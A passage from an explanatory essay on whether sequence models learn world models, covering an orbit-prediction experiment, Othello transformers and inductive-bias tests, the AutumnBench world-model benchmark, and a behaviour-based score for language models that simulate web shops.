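This result is less surprising given that Kepler accurately predicted planetary positions from the geometry of ellipses, without a theory of force. A model that only has to predict positions can do the same. The experiment is good evidence that this transformer did not organise its knowledge around Newton's law, but it provides little evidence about whether that knowledge was adequate for predicting orbits.

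The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at 10 of them. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law on request, so the poor estimates show only that they didn't recognise where to apply it.

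### Othello: the board in the activations

Othello is the standard test case for whether sequence models learn more than how to predict the next step. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flipping their opponent's discs. The training data list only the squares where players moved and don't show the board.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained two transformers on such lists for *Emergent World Representations* (2023), one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both models nearly always predicted legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from their activations. When Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on the same two models, the results were very different:

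| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | Legal games, 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The synthetic model's behaviour agrees with the probes, but the championship model's does not. The reason may be the same as with the shortest routes. Good players avoid many legal moves, so imitating them hardly requires a model to distinguish the legal moves they avoid from illegal ones.

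The 2025 study trained five new networks of different types on 20 million games. Their top predictions were legal more than 99% of the time. For each new task, the experimenters gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on 100 labelled positions. They wanted to know whether the networks merged different boards that happened to allow the same next moves, so they calculated $D$ separately for such pairs:

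| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks were worse at separating boards with the same legal moves. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board itself. The predicted boards were often wrong, but the wrong ones frequently had exactly the right legal next moves. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover just enough of the board to tell which moves are legal, the distinction their training rewarded.

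The networks merge such boards only partially, since a network that always gave them the same answer would score 0. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, and the comparison does not control for this. A network that represented all 64 squares perfectly might still give similar boards similar answers, which would lower its score. The scores for $R$, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, are harder to dismiss because they show that the order of the moves often affected a network's answer even when the board was the same.

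These results don't contradict the evidence from probes, because a probe finds information that the activations contain, while the inductive-bias test finds which information the network relies on when it learns from a few examples. Four of the five networks (all but the transformer) carry forward a fixed-size summary of the game and never process the earlier moves again. If that summary were identical for two boards, the network would make the same predictions for both as play continued, even after their legal moves diverged. So these networks probably represent most such boards differently, and then extrapolate as if the boards were more alike than they are.

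The networks' performance on other tasks supports the same conclusion. When the experimenters trained the transformer to tell which colour had more discs on the board, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical network with no earlier training on Othello. Predicting moves had evidently taught the transformer something useful about the board.

That comparison also raises a doubt about the inductive-bias scores. The network that had never seen Othello was the worse learner, but it scored 0.71 for $R$ and 0.84 for $D$, better than the trained network's 0.70 and 0.62. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transfer better to new board tasks. They give correlations between the ratio $R/(1-D)$ and accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for three tasks, but omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same three values with a minus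 sign, so a higher ratio went with worse accuracy. Much of this pattern comes from a single untrained network with a ratio of about 23, when the others are all below 5. So the figures don't show that good scores are harmful, but they don't support the paper's claim either.

The disagreement about Othello is also partly about what counts as representing the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that probes gave different results depending on whether discs were labelled by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. The inductive-bias test avoids that choice because it depends only on whether two boards are the same. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that an Othello model computes the board with many separate rules of thumb. Such rules could make the board easy to decode in ordinary games without amounting to one procedure that works in every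 game.

### Does it help to hide the task?

The tests so far compare a model with an environment that the experimenters already had in mind, after training on a task that may not have required the model to learn that environment. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, try to separate what an agent learns from the task it will face. Their protocol, WorldTest, lets the agent explore an environment without rewards for as long as it chooses, and reset it at any time. The agent then receives a task in a modified version of the environment.

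They built a benchmark called AutumnBench from 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. Each has three tasks, which makes 129:

- Masked-frame prediction: the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- Change detection: one of the rules changes during play, and the agent has to identify when.
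- Planning: the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models. The human score was 90.2%, and the best of the five models, o3, scored 27.5%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 19.8% on change detection, 44.2% on masked frames and 55.8% on planning. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so the gap between people and the best models may now be smaller.

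About 20 people tried each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their scores, which the researchers chose to represent an engaged participant. On a task marked only right or wrong, the human score is full marks if roughly a fifth of the people succeed. Each model had one attempt. The comparison therefore exaggerates people's advantage over the models tested, though people probably are better at these tasks.

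An agent can also score low for reasons other than a poor model of the environment. An agent with direct access to the true program behind each world still did significantly worse than the human baseline on all three kinds of task, because it planned with a limited search.

The models also explored less well than people. People triggered 92.5% of the rules in a world on average while exploring, whereas the original five models triggered between 69% and 83%. People often reset the world and repeated similar actions, as if testing a hypothesis, but Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. An agent that never triggers a rule has little chance to learn it, however well it reasons from what it sees.

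Success isn't always informative either. An agent that acted at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine worlds.

Hiding the task helps because an agent that might have to detect a change in any rule has a reason to learn them all, whereas one that knows it will have to leave the maze quickly can ignore everything else. However, agents are told beforehand which of the three kinds of task to expect, and only the details are hidden, such as which rule will change. An agent can therefore prepare for that kind of task and do well with a model that is wrong about anything that such tasks don't test.

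The odds of A against B are an example. Change detection counts a change only when the agent sees something that was impossible under the old rules. A fall in the probability of A after "left" from 0.7 to 0.5 would not count, since both rooms were already possible. A masked-frame task could ask which room the agent had entered, but the best answer shows only that A is more likely. A planning task to reach B doesn't test the agent's estimate of these odds, because "left" is the only way there. The accurate agent and the fifty-fifty agent could therefore get almost identical scores, even though 17 of the benchmark's 43 worlds involve chance.

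So hiding the task widens the sample of tasks, but the results still depend on that sample. In the terms of value equivalence, the agent has to be right for a larger set of functions, which the benchmark's designers still choose. They describe the benchmark as extensible and could add tasks about probabilities. But any finite list of task types will have gaps, and training on the list won't reward agents for learning what it leaves out.

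### Scoring a world model by an agent's decisions

Some researchers embrace this dependence. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study language models that stand in for an environment, for example by predicting the web page that an online shop will show after a click. Developers usually judge such a model by how closely its text matches the real page. Huang and colleagues instead ask whether an agent would take the same next action on the predicted page as on the real one.

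To measure this, they use recorded shopping sessions and a fixed language model, Qwen3-8B, as a reference agent. The score is

$$R_{\text{beh}} = -\,\big|\,\bar\ell(a^* \mid h, \hat s) - \bar\ell(a^* \mid h, s)\,\big|$$

where $h$ is the session so far, $s$ is the real page, $\hat s$ is the predicted page and $a^*$ is the action that came next in the recording. $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the reference agent gives to that action. The best possible score is 0, which means that the predicted page makes the recorded action exactly as likely as the real page does. A page that makes the right choice too obvious loses points as well, because an agent might then succeed in the simulated shop and fail in the real one.

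The researchers compared this score with others on two kinds of damaged page. One kind was missing only irrelevant products, and the other was missing the product the agent wanted. A good measure should give the first kind a better score.

| Measure | Irrelevant products missing | Wanted product missing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-consistency score (rescaled, 1 is best) | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Token overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
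| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The text-based measures and the judge all preferred the page on which the agent could not buy what it wanted.

Huang and colleagues then used the score as a reward to train a world model further. In their main setting, the share of its predicted shop pages that exactly matched the real ones barely changed, from 79.05% to 79.19%. They also had agents plan a sequence of actions inside the model and replayed those actions in the real shop. Of the tasks that GPT-4o could complete in the real shop, the share it also completed in this replay rose from 76% to 84%. For Qwen3-8B, the reference agent, it rose from 34.5% to 48.3%. For GPT-5 it rose only from 73% to 74%, a difference of at most two tasks.

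This is close to value equivalence, with an agent's choices in place of values, and it has the same weakness. The score depends on one reference agent and on whichever actions were recorded. If that agent ignores delivery times, the world model can generate false ones without lowering its score. The gains for GPT-4o suggest that different agents attend to many of the same things, but a model with a perfect score could still mislead a customer who needs a parcel by Friday.
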